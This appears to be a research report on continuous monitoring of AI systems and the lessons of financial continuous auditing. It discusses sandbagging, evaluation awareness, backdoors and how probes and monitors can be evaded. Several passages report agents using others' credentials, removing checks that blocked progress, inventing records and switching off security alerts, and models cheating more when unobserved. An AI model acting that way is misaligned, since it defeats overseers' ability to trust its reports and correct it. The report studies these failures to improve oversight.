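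Multiple-choice answers can also provide clues to sandbagging. A model that guesses at random gets a predictable share right, so one that scores well below that share must know which answers to avoid. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had been told to underperform, and it detected nothing. But one Llama model chose option E 21.1 percentage points more often than before. A monitor could easily detect that shift against a baseline of honest answers, but it would not have that baseline if the model sandbagged at the audit. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns against relying on its own detection signal alone.

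*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that activation-based detectors vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers an account of how sandbagging works that auditors could use to bring out withheld capability.

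For now, the best protection against sandbagging is to deal with it at the audit. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging. The auditor would then need to record both the trained copy's score, which is better evidence for a claim about the most the model can do, and the ordinary answers of the model that the provider will serve, which are the right baseline for a monitor.

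### Tests that the model or the provider recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort tests of both capability and propensity (what a model tends to do). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities if it expects a high score to lead to retraining or withdrawal. On a propensity test, it might appear more honest or cooperative than it would be in ordinary use.

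Developers have reported more evaluation awareness over the past year or so. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one OpenAI training run. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic also found more explicit awareness in Opus 4.8 than in recent models. One set of automated tests suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that this result was wrong. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

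Counts of how often a model explicitly mentions being tested may be too low, because, as OpenAI warns, its reasoning about oversight may not remain legible in its written chain of thought. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge model scored the evidence in each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

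A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. On a task that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. However, Fable 5.2 still cheated on a task from a public benchmark with exploitable flaws. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

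If Fable 5.2 responded to every probe as it does to a benchmark, a monitor would record a cheating rate of about 7% at the audit and every month afterwards, and would raise no alarm even if the rate in ordinary use was 34%. A monitor could also overstate an improvement between versions. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the cheating rate fell by 46 points with the benchmark sentence but by only 23 points without it.

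Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen on whether models respect warnings. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test and in roughly similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

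This may be because some models misunderstood what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The real cases only approximately matched the test cases, so some of the gap could have other causes.

Models can behave differently when told they might be monitored, and no single correction for this would work for every model. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. Telling them that someone might monitor their answers, rather than that nobody would, changed how often they followed the rule by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model.

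A monitor that estimates how often a model cheats needs the model to behave naturally. Natural behaviour isn't necessary for a monitor that detects changed weights by comparing log probabilities after the single letter "x".

A provider that recognises the probes is a more serious problem for an identity claim, because it could treat them differently from customers' requests. An operator can make recognition harder by using realistic requests and never repeating them. If the auditor recorded answers to 36,500 probes, the monitor could send 100 unused ones every day for a year and have a baseline for each. Realism is difficult to maintain, though. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that a simulation built from real conversations can still look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent responses, and that newer models may recognise an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic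 to the previous generation.

### Abilities that no probe exercises

Even a large set of probes covers only a small part of what a language model can do. A monitor can sometimes detect a change in an ability it doesn't test. Gao and colleagues, for example, used fragments of Wikipedia to detect that a model had been trained on computer code. But if the model already had an ability at the time of the audit and no test required it, neither the audit nor the monitor would reveal it.

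In some cases no amount of querying would reveal a hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests it on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

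Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered versions differ, even if they can query both. The proof relies on digital signatures, which are easy to produce with a secret key but practically impossible to forge without it. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would amount to forging a signature.

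Every monitor based on queries can detect a change only if at least some answers differ. If a backdoor appeared after the audit but didn't change the answers to the monitor's queries, the energy distance would stay at its usual level, and CUSUM and e-processes would accumulate no evidence of a change.

The result assumes a dishonest trainer, a secure signature scheme, and a tester who has limited computing power and sees only the classifier's outputs. It proves that this is possible, but doesn't show that any AI company has done it. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for testers who can inspect the weights, but it covers only two simple kinds of model and also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

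Later work limits how far the result extends. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted only through the labels on a model's training examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out the rule that triggers the backdoor. The attacker's own training procedure learned the rule from those examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

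Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. This is reassuring for a developer worried about contaminated training data, but it helps an outside monitor much less, because the monitor has neither the weights nor examples of the trigger.

Some defences don't require anyone to find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, including its random choices, or adding random noise to each input to disrupt a trigger. Noise works only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger can alter the input, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. A cryptographic statement of which weights are running would reveal whether a provider had changed them after an audit to add a backdoor, but it would not help with a backdoor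 already in the audited weights.

### Rare behaviour

If a model does something harmful in one interaction per million, a monitor that sends 100 representative probes a day will take an average of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to encounter one case. The chance that it encounters none in a given year is about 96%. Even if the rate rose tenfold, the average wait would be almost three years.

Real traffic provides far more data. A service with 10 million interactions a day would have about ten cases among them. Nobody could read every interaction, so the provider would need a classifier to flag suspicious ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless interactions, it would produce about 10,000 false flags a day. Even if it caught all ten real cases, only about one flag in 1,000 would be genuine. At three minutes per flag, reading them all would take 500 hours a day, or the full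 working day of more than 60 people.

Counting the flags instead of reading them doesn't solve the problem. If the harmful behaviour doubled from 10 cases a day to 20, the expected number of daily flags would rise from 10,010 to 10,020, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 100. A CUSUM monitor tuned to this increase would gain about 0.005 nats of evidence a day, so it would take about five years to reach the alarm threshold of 9.21 used earlier. The false-positive rate would also have to stay almost perfectly constant throughout, but an ordinary change in what users ask could easily alter it.

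A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it also has a 0.1% false-positive rate and checks only the 10,000 or so conversations that the first one flagged. If its errors are independent, about ten false flags a day remain alongside the ten real cases, and people can read them all. A doubling of the harmful behaviour would then trigger an alarm in four or five days. In practice, both classifiers may wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, such as a lesson on computer security. If the second one repeated 10% of the first one's mistakes, 1,000 false flags a day would remain.

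A provider with only one classifier could read a random sample of its flags. Reading 100 a day would turn up a real case about every ten days, much faster than the 27 years a probe would take to find one. But the provider would learn nothing about the cases the classifier misses. If it misses half, the five missed cases are among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, and a reader would have to read about 2 million of them to find one.

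Targeted probes are useful if somebody knows which conditions to test, because behaviour that is rare overall may be common under particular conditions. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is on a certain topic, and the harmful behaviour occurs in 1% of those and nowhere else. The overall rate is still one per million, but sending all 100 daily probes on that topic would turn up about one case a day.

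Adversarial auditing searches for such conditions. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for failures in its models. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records without telling the user. But РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that this method does not show how often the problems occur in real use. An auditor that finds ten cases in a million deliberate attempts knows that the behaviour exists and how to trigger it, but needs real traffic to estimate its frequency.

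### Capability that grows outside the model

A model's capability depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes its actions to the task. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day in September. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. (Context is the text that a model has available while it works.)

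The failure rate therefore fell from 37.3% to 0.1% without a change of model. The Foundation treats the lower score as the one for comparing companies, because the standard harness doesn't favour any provider. The higher score is more relevant to claims about the most a model can do, since it shows what the model can achieve with suitable software. An auditor who had used only the standard harness and concluded that the model could not exceed 70% would have been wrong.

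Users and other companies keep developing harnesses after a model's release, so a claim about the upper limit of its capabilities can become false without any action by the provider. Probes to the bare endpoint can't detect this growth in capability because they test the model without a harness.

To check for this, an operator can run two series of tests. The first repeats the audit's tasks with the audit's harness, so a change in the score suggests that the model or the service has changed. The second runs the same tasks with the best harness then available. If only the second score rises, the software around the model is the likely cause. Long tasks make the second series expensive, so it may be practical only every few months or after a major new harness appears. It also can't include harnesses that companies or attackers keep private, which could be the most capable.

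An auditor can reduce the problem by listing the harness among a finding's assumptions. The claim is then narrower, for example that the model scored below 70% with a particular harness and budget. The narrower claim is easier to defend but less useful to someone who wants to know what a determined user could achieve.

### Systems that only the developer uses

An outside monitor needs an endpoint to send probes to. Developers often use models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An outsider has no baseline for these models and no answers to compare.

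Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to the public. They want audits to cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. An internal model may have access to company code and computers that customers don't have, and may lack some of the public product's safeguards. In that case, monitoring the public endpoint would provide very little information about the riskier system.

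OpenAI's monitoring covers training and internal use, but one of its internal cases shows that a system with enough access can interfere with the monitor. A user told an agent not to send messages through Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Infobae, the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. After that, a lack of alerts did not mean that nothing was wrong. To guard against this, a monitor can send a regular signal that it is still working, from a system the agent can't control, so that a missing signal raises an alarm.

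Outsiders still have to trust the company to report what its monitors find. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public information, including model internals, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records could help an auditor check whether a list of internal models is complete, because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, which should appear in them. If senior managers falsified the records, the auditor might still miss a model, just as a financial auditor can miss fraud by top management. Only the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

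## How does continuous auditing work in financial reporting, and what has it found?

Financial auditors traditionally tested a company's controls on a fixed cycle, often months after the transactions. (A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a second signature on large payments.) Continuous auditing automates part of this work, running tests every day, week or month, often on all of a company's transactions instead of a sample. Accountants were discussing the idea by the 1970s, but the best-known early designs date from around 1990.

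### Two early designs

In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989), Groomer and Murthy proposed embedded audit modules, which are pieces of code inside the company's own software. Each module examines every transaction as the software processes it and copies any that meet the auditor's conditions into a separate file. For example, an auditor might want a copy of every payment made to a supplier on the day that supplier was added to the system. The drawbacks are that a module may slow down software the company depends on, and that the programmers who maintain the software may be able to alter the module.

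AT&T's Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS), which Vasarhelyi and Halper described in 1991, required almost no changes to the software it audited. AT&T's computers already produced daily reports for managers, and CPAS sent a copy of each report to a separate workstation, extracted the figures and stored them in a database. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, calls this the measurement phase and treats adding code to the audited system as a later step, which would allow deeper checks but be more intrusive.

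The workstation analysed the figures in two stages, using metrics and then analytics. Metrics are direct measurements, such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total amount billed. Analytics are relationships that should hold between metrics. For example, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed a check and any increase in the value of invoices held back. If $10 million of invoices arrive, $200,000 fail and the held-back total rises by $300,000, the company should bill $9.5 million. If it bills only $9.1 million, $400,000 is missing, even though $9.1 million might be an ordinary day's total.

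CPAS raised an alarm if a metric or an analytic was too far from its standard. Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The lowest concerns faults in the auditing system itself, the second goes to operating managers, the third calls in an auditor, and the highest warns top management of a crisis.

The same method can link figures across a whole process. Vasarhelyi illustrates this with an invented system that bills long-distance calls, using records that arrive on magnetic tape from other telephone companies. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, and a call costs $0.71. A discount of 25% applies to 47% of the charges. One tape should therefore lead to bills of

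130,000/2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400.

If 100 tapes produced bills of $2.5 million instead of $3.5 million, call records had probably gone missing, and the ratios at each step would help locate the loss.

These ratios can also change for harmless reasons. In the example, the Bell companies send about 2.7 tapes per dataset and the independent companies about 0.7, so an average of 2.3 means that 80% of the datasets come from Bell companies. If each group supplied half the datasets one day, the ratio would be 1.7, below the range of 1.8 to 2.8 that Vasarhelyi gives for a fairly stable process, even if every tape were in order. An auditor can avoid this false alarm by setting a separate standard for each group.

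The unit of measurement also affects what an auditor notices. In another invented example, an electricity company rejects about 1% of its billing records from three districts because of errors, but those records cover 5% of the electricity. In Queens, the figures are 1.4% of records and 11.6% of electricity. An auditor who counted only records might see no reason to investigate there.

Collecting the figures was easier than deciding which values should trigger an alarm. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations lacked the data and experience to set these thresholds, and hoped they would learn by using a system like CPAS. His team assembled its rules from manuals, system charts, managers and auditors, and he admits that "there was very little validation of the rules". An AT&T auditor therefore had little basis for judging how often an alarm would be right.

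The team tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. CFO magazine reported in 2002 that AT&T tested CPAS for four years but never put it into regular use. One reason was that other departments opposed it. Vasarhelyi recalled them objecting, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring". His answer was that auditing is supervision.

### Who monitors and who audits

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, has since defined the boundary between monitoring and auditing that AT&T's departments were arguing about. In finance, "continuous monitoring" usually means management's checks on its own operations. The IIA's *Continuous Auditing* (2015) divides the work among three "lines of defence". The first two lines, operating managers and departments such as compliance and risk management, do the monitoring. The third line is internal auditors, who work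 for the company but should be independent of the managers they examine. They run their own continuous audits and also test whether management's monitoring is reliable.

(External auditors can do continuous auditing too. Compact quotes a definition from the accounting firm KPMG that covers both kinds of auditor.)

The more management monitors, the less detailed testing internal auditors have to do themselves. For example, if managers check every payment for duplicates, the auditors can stop running the same test and examine the monitor instead. The IIA suggests that they look at which anomalies it detected, what management did about them, and whether the fixes lasted. They should also check who can change the monitoring software, since a manager who can raise an alarm threshold can keep a problem out of the reports.

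Auditors start many tests and later hand them over to management. The IIA warns that auditors who keep control of a test after the handover may lose their objectivity, because they would eventually have to judge their own work.

Continuous auditing usually means testing at regular intervals rather than instantaneously. The IIA's examples include daily tests for duplicate invoices, payroll tests every pay period, monthly tests of company purchase cards, and quarterly scans for missing software updates. The right frequency depends on the risk, the business cycle and how closely management already monitors the activity.

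Auditors can also monitor the controls themselves. At a first audit they record how each automated control is configured, such as the amount above which a sale needs credit approval, and later they check whether anyone has changed it. The IIA expects such changes to be infrequent and regards frequent ones as a reason to trust the control less. These checks can warn auditors early, because controls often deteriorate before errors appear in the accounts.

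Vasarhelyi points out that a thoroughly tested system can run unchanged for many years and still produce wrong results, because someone has changed another system that feeds it or a manual step that comes before it.

### Exceptions and anomalies

Continuous auditing uses two kinds of test. Fixed rules produce exceptions, which are records that break a rule, such as a card purchase above the cardholder's limit or from a prohibited merchant. Statistical comparisons produce anomalies, which depart from normal behaviour without breaking any rule. For example, overtime far above that of colleagues in the same job is an anomaly, but the employee may have worked those hours.

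An exception is easier to act on, because the auditor can name the rule and the record that broke it. But people who know the rules can work around them. Vasarhelyi gives the example of a manager with a $1,000 limit who splits larger purchases into smaller ones. Eleven purchases of $950 would each be within the limit, but a test of monthly totals would catch them. One of the IIA's examples flags cardholders outside the purchasing department who spend more than $10,000 a month, and the eleven purchases total $10,450.

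Some tests lie between the two. The IIA suggests highlighting any account whose balance differs by more than 25% from the previous year's. The cut-off is fixed, but no company policy prohibits a balance from growing by 30%, so auditors should ask about a flagged account rather than treat it as a violation.

### Errors planted in hospital purchasing data

In *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu (2014) combined the two kinds of test in one system. They used nine months of procurement data from ten facilities of a large health-care provider, with between 330,000 and 550,000 records for each of the three activities of ordering, receiving and paying for goods.

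The first layer uses fixed rules to find faulty records, such as an order with a negative quantity or a payment without a matching order. Removing these records first keeps them from distorting the second layer, which models how the activities depend on one another. For example, goods that a hospital orders this week should arrive over the following days, and payments should follow. The researchers call these relationships continuity equations. They resemble the ratios in the telephone example, except that a statistical program estimates them from past data and allows for delays.

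The researchers fitted their models to 100 days of data and used them to forecast later days. They then planted errors in the later data and counted an error as detected if the recorded total was too far from the forecast.

The forecasts were off by about 40% on average, which severely limits what the models can detect. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, an average miss of 40% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 50%. The chance of detecting an inflated daily total depends on how much it is inflated and how many false alarms the auditor will accept.

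| Size of the error in one day's total | Chance of an alarm if 5% of normal days trigger one | Chance of an alarm if 0.1% of normal days trigger one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 17% | 1% |
| 100% | 52% | 10% |
| 200% | 98% | 76% |

These are rough calculations, not the study's own results. Both settings would almost always miss an error of 10%, and the looser setting would catch only about half of doubled totals. If the provider ran a separate model for each of the three activities at each of the ten facilities, the looser setting would also produce about 1.5 false alarms a day. The stricter setting would produce about one a month but would miss nine out of ten doubled totals.

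Missing a 50% error on a single day may not matter for the annual accounts, since the error is only about 0.2% of a year's purchases. But a fraudster could repeat it, and any inflation that began before the 100 days would already be in the baseline.

Daily totals are better than weekly ones for finding brief errors. If one day's total doubles, the total for a five-day week rises by only 20%. Weekly totals are steadier because ups and downs on different days partly cancel out. If the days are independent, the standard deviation falls from 50% for daily totals to about 22% for weekly ones. The one-day error is therefore two standard deviations in the daily data but less than one in the weekly data. An error that lasts all week, however, stands out much more clearly in the weekly total than in any one day's total.

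An audit that runs every day can also correct an error before the next forecast. Suppose a model bases half of tomorrow's forecast on today's total, and today's true total of 100 is recorded as 200. Tomorrow's forecast will then be 50 too high, which can cause a false alarm if tomorrow is normal or hide an error if tomorrow's total is also inflated. Kogan and colleagues simulated an auditor who investigates each alarm and corrects any error at once, and found that the models detected planted errors better that way. They concluded that continuous auditing of all of a company's data can give superior results, but only if audit practice changes to make use of it.

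The benefit depends on people responding quickly. A company that runs the models daily but reviews the alarms once a quarter would leave each error in the data long enough to distort many later forecasts. The results also likely overstate how well such models would find deliberate manipulation, because the planted errors were random, whereas someone committing fraud would probably choose amounts and dates that looked ordinary.

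### Siemens and the flood of alarms

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2006) describes a pilot in which Siemens' internal IT audit department in the United States tried continuous auditing on the company's controls instead of its transactions. An independent program read the settings of Siemens' business software but could not change them, which avoided most of the objections to embedded modules.

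The team started from the department's existing manual audit programme. It expected much of the work to require human judgement, but more of it could be written as explicit rules than people had assumed. Some steps mixed the two, so the team had to separate the judgement from the rules before it could automate anything.

A major difficulty was the volume of alarms. If many business units share a setting, one change to it can trigger an alarm for every unit, and an auditor who receives them all may overlook an unrelated one. The researchers proposed organising alarms in a hierarchy and sending each one only to the people responsible for handling it. This reduces the number each person has to read, but it would not make a poorly chosen rule more accurate.

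The IIA also warns of "a high volume of flagged transactions" when a company first introduces continuous auditing. It expects the workload to fall as the company improves its controls and the auditors refine their tests. That is plausible for a stable business, but a company that keeps buying other firms or replacing its software may face a high volume of flags repeatedly.

### Adoption

Industries that already recorded every transaction electronically were the first to take an interest in continuous auditing. CFO magazine reported in 2002 that Citibank, Schwab and PayPal were testing continuous auditing software, and that internal audit departments were ahead of the independent accounting firms. John Fogarty of Deloitte & Touche said the accounting firms were slower because their clients were reluctant to install software they didn't fully understand. He added that large companies seldom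 used a single accounting system, so automated techniques would work on only some of their systems.

In a 2006 survey by PricewaterhouseCoopers, half of the companies reported some form of continuous auditing or monitoring in their internal audit function, up from 35% a year earlier. "Some form" could include a single monthly test for duplicate payments, so this is weak evidence that companies had changed how they audited. A later article in Compact reported from another survey that continuous auditing and monitoring were gaining ground because of greater awareness, better tools and a desire for cheaper assurance, although the article itself was about how to overcome companies' hesitation.

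The cost of starting may explain part of that hesitation, since a company pays most of it before knowing what the system will find. Vasarhelyi expected a system like CPAS to cost more to set up than a traditional audit, because someone has to describe the audited system in detail and keep the description up to date. The IIA recommends introducing continuous auditing in phases over two or more years.

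### What stayed periodic

Continuous auditing has changed the timing of internal audits more than that of external ones. The IIA suggests that companies schedule each department's audits according to its risk and rate of change, instead of on a standard rotation of one, two or three years. It also says that continuous tests could lengthen the time between traditional audits.

The external auditor of a large American listed company still gives an opinion on the financial statements once a year. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 also requires a yearly opinion on the company's internal controls over financial reporting. The auditor traditionally reviews the quarterly accounts too, but a review consists mainly of questioning managers and comparing figures, and doesn't lead to an opinion.

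The auditor's opinion on controls applies to the last day of the company's financial year. If a control failed in March and the company repaired it in October, the auditor could still conclude in December that the controls were effective. Continuous testing might have recorded all seven months of the failure, but investors would not normally see that record.

Part of the reason is a lack of demand. An investor who receives quarterly accounts has limited use for a daily opinion on them, and the company, which pays for the audit, has little reason to buy one. Section 409 of the same Act requires companies to disclose important changes in their finances on a "rapid and current basis", but it doesn't require an auditor to confirm each disclosure.

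Some audit work is also hard to do continuously, however much a company spends. Accounts contain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay or how much value a factory has lost, and managers usually settle these when they close the books. Brian Kinman of PricewaterhouseCoopers told the publication CFO that, because of this, nobody could audit a company in real time. His argument is strong against a daily opinion on the whole accounts, but weaker against continuous checks on payments or payroll, which involve little estimation.

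Auditor independence is a further obstacle. Some supporters of continuous auditing wanted the software to shut down a company's transaction system whenever it detected a serious violation, according to CFO. Such software would be one of the company's controls, so an external auditor who ran it would have to give a year-end opinion on controls that included its own program. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act generally bars external auditors from designing a client's financial information systems or doing its internal audit work, which leaves them little room to run its continuous checks.

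### Enron and WorldCom

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telecommunications company WorldCom in July 2002. Arthur Andersen had audited both. That July, Vasarhelyi and his Rutgers colleagues Alexander Kogan and Michael Alles published *Would Continuous Auditing Have Prevented the Enron Mess?* in The CPA Journal. Other researchers argued that continuous checks might have revealed the cash-flow problems at both companies in time to save them.

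The two frauds present different problems for a monitor. Enron moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Under the rules of the time, it could leave a partnership out only if outside investors had put in at least 3% of the partnership's capital. One partnership, Chewco, fell short because of a side agreement about part of the outsiders' money. A program could easily check a percentage against the 3% minimum, but to catch Chewco it would also have needed to know about the side agreement, which would not appear in an ordinary stream of transactions.

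WorldCom's fraud left clearer traces in its records. The company paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls, which was an ordinary running cost. Over five quarters, it recorded about $3.8 billion of these fees as investments, which inflated its reported profits. Kuhn and Sutton (2006), in *Learning from WorldCom*, worked out how a continuous system could have detected such entries. A rule flagging large transfers from running costs to investments would have been a natural choice.

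A statistical model of WorldCom's published figures could easily have missed the fraud. An investigation for WorldCom's board later found that the company had reported line costs (the fees for carrying calls) of about 42% of revenue, when the true figure often exceeded 50%. Managers made false entries to keep that ratio steady, so a monitor that compared it from quarter to quarter would have found nothing unusual. The right rule would still have flagged the fraud as an exception.

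Kuhn and Sutton designed their tests after the fraud was public, when it was easier to know where to look. In 2000 an auditor would have had to choose those tests from many others and then persuade somebody to act on the alarms. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the entries in 2002 by searching the accounts and questioning the people responsible. An automated rule might have revealed them a year or more earlier, but auditors would still have had to be willing to challenge senior managers.

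Those managers could also have interfered with the system. Don Schulman of PricewaterhouseCoopers Consulting told CFO that a chief executive who wants to cheat can take a transaction out of the system and tell the finance chief to change it. Vasarhelyi himself accepted that if management is "really crooked", it will find another way. The evidence suggests that continuous auditing can detect mistakes and unsophisticated fraud sooner, and can force dishonest executives to involve more people or leave more records. It can't replace an auditor who is prepared to confront them.

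### A log of the auditors' own work

Enron's collapse also raised doubts about its auditor, Andersen, whose staff had destroyed Enron documents. In *Restoring Auditor Credibility*, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi (2004) proposed that a continuous auditing system should keep a log of its own operation, which they compared to an aircraft's black box. The log would record the auditors' actions, and a third party would control it so that neither the auditors nor the company could rewrite it.

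Suppose an auditor raises the threshold for flagging large transfers from $1 million to $50 million, and six months later investigators find a series of false transfers of $20 million each. Without a log, the auditor could say that the system had never flagged them. A log would show investigators who raised the threshold and when, how many alarms had sounded before the change, and which alarms the auditor had closed without an investigation.

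The log addresses a weakness that automation creates. In a manual audit, skipping a test leaves a gap in the working papers that a reviewer can notice, but an automated test with a threshold too high to flag much still appears to run normally every night. The IIA advises internal auditors to examine changes to management's monitoring software for the same reason, and the log would extend that scrutiny to the auditors' own tests.

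Auditors might well resist such a record, because a lawyer could use it against them after any failure, even an honest mistake. They might also become reluctant to turn off useless tests, which would make alarm floods worse. A log can show that an auditor closed an alarm after two minutes, but another expert would still have to decide whether that was long enough.

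## Which parts of the financial practice carry over to AI systems?

A tamper-proof log of thresholds and closed alarms would work as well for monitoring AI systems as for monitoring accounts. Other parts of continuous auditing depend on features of accounts that AI systems lack. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists finance, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and environmental regulation as fields that already monitor systems continuously, but leaves the question of which of their principles apply to AI for future work.

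Most of the financial practice carries over to identity claims and to the settings around a model. Much of it carries over to floor claims, and very little to ceiling claims.

| Point of comparison | Financial reporting | AI system | Does the practice carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | Past transactions and the controls over them | What a system does and what it could do | For what it does |
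| Records | Finite and usually complete | Past requests are finite, possible prompts are not | For past requests |
| Fixed rules | Spending limits, approvals, matching documents | Model version, settings, tools, permissions | Yes, with inside access |
| Outside confirmation | Banks, customers, suppliers | Reference copies for identity, reruns for floor claims, nothing for unused ability | Not for ceiling claims |
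| Materiality | An amount of money | No common unit or agreed threshold | Only claim by claim |
| Who runs the monitor | Managers, whose monitoring internal auditors test | The developer, and outsiders who can reach the endpoint | Yes |
| What an alarm leads to | Someone traces a record and corrects it | Someone has to work out what changed and whether it matters | For settings more than for behaviour |

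### Versions, settings and permissions

Checks of automated controls carry over most directly. When a control's setting no longer matches the baseline, auditors who follow the IIA's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025) check whether the change was authorised and appropriate.

An AI auditor with inside access could do the same. At the audit, the auditor would record the system prompt, the tools the model may use, the list of people who can switch off logging, and a hash of the weights (a short code that changes if the weights do). A program would compare these with the live system every night, without false alarms from sampling noise. A mismatch would be an exception in the accounting sense, because the auditor could name the setting, its old value and its new one.

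Anthropic's problems with Claude Code show what such a check would miss. Within a day, a nightly comparison would have flagged the lower reasoning effort and the new instruction to keep answers short. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning would have appeared only as a new software version. Anthropic made all three changes itself, so a check for authorisation would probably have passed them. Somebody would still have had to test how they affected the answers.

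Ristea and Mavroudis found that AI providers change their configurations often. An auditor who treated every change as an exception would soon be flooded with alarms, as Siemens was, so the auditor and the developer would have to agree in advance which settings matter.

The records may also be missing. A company can hardly pay a supplier without recording the payment, so most of the ledger exists before an auditor asks for it, but a fairness score exists only if somebody decides to calculate and keep it. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on the software-sharing site GitHub in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*. The developers had called functions from specialised libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability and security 5,733 times, but generally did not log the resulting measures.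 The researchers chose projects that already gave some attention to these matters, so ordinary projects probably log even less. Large AI companies may keep much better records, but the study did not cover them.

### Shifts in behaviour

A change in a model's answers is more like an anomaly than a violation, since it breaks no rule but gives the auditor a reason to ask questions.

Even a rule with a fixed cut-off becomes statistical when an auditor applies it to a model's scores. Adding up a ledger twice should give the same total, but *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that the same evaluation of the same AI system can give different scores on different days. Suppose a developer claims that a system passes at least 80% of a set of tasks, and its true pass rate is exactly 80%. The system will score below 80% in about 44% of runs of 100 independent tasks. An auditor who reported each low score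 as a violation would often be wrong, so the rule needs a margin for chance.

Materiality is harder to transfer. Financial auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives a company that earns $200 million a threshold of $10 million. They can add an error in travel expenses to an error in the value of stock because both are in dollars. AI test scores have no such common unit, so a three-point fall in a model's translation score doesn't offset a three-point rise in its ability to write exploits. Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditing has no agreed counterpart to materiality, such as a standard for how large a change in capability should require a new certification.

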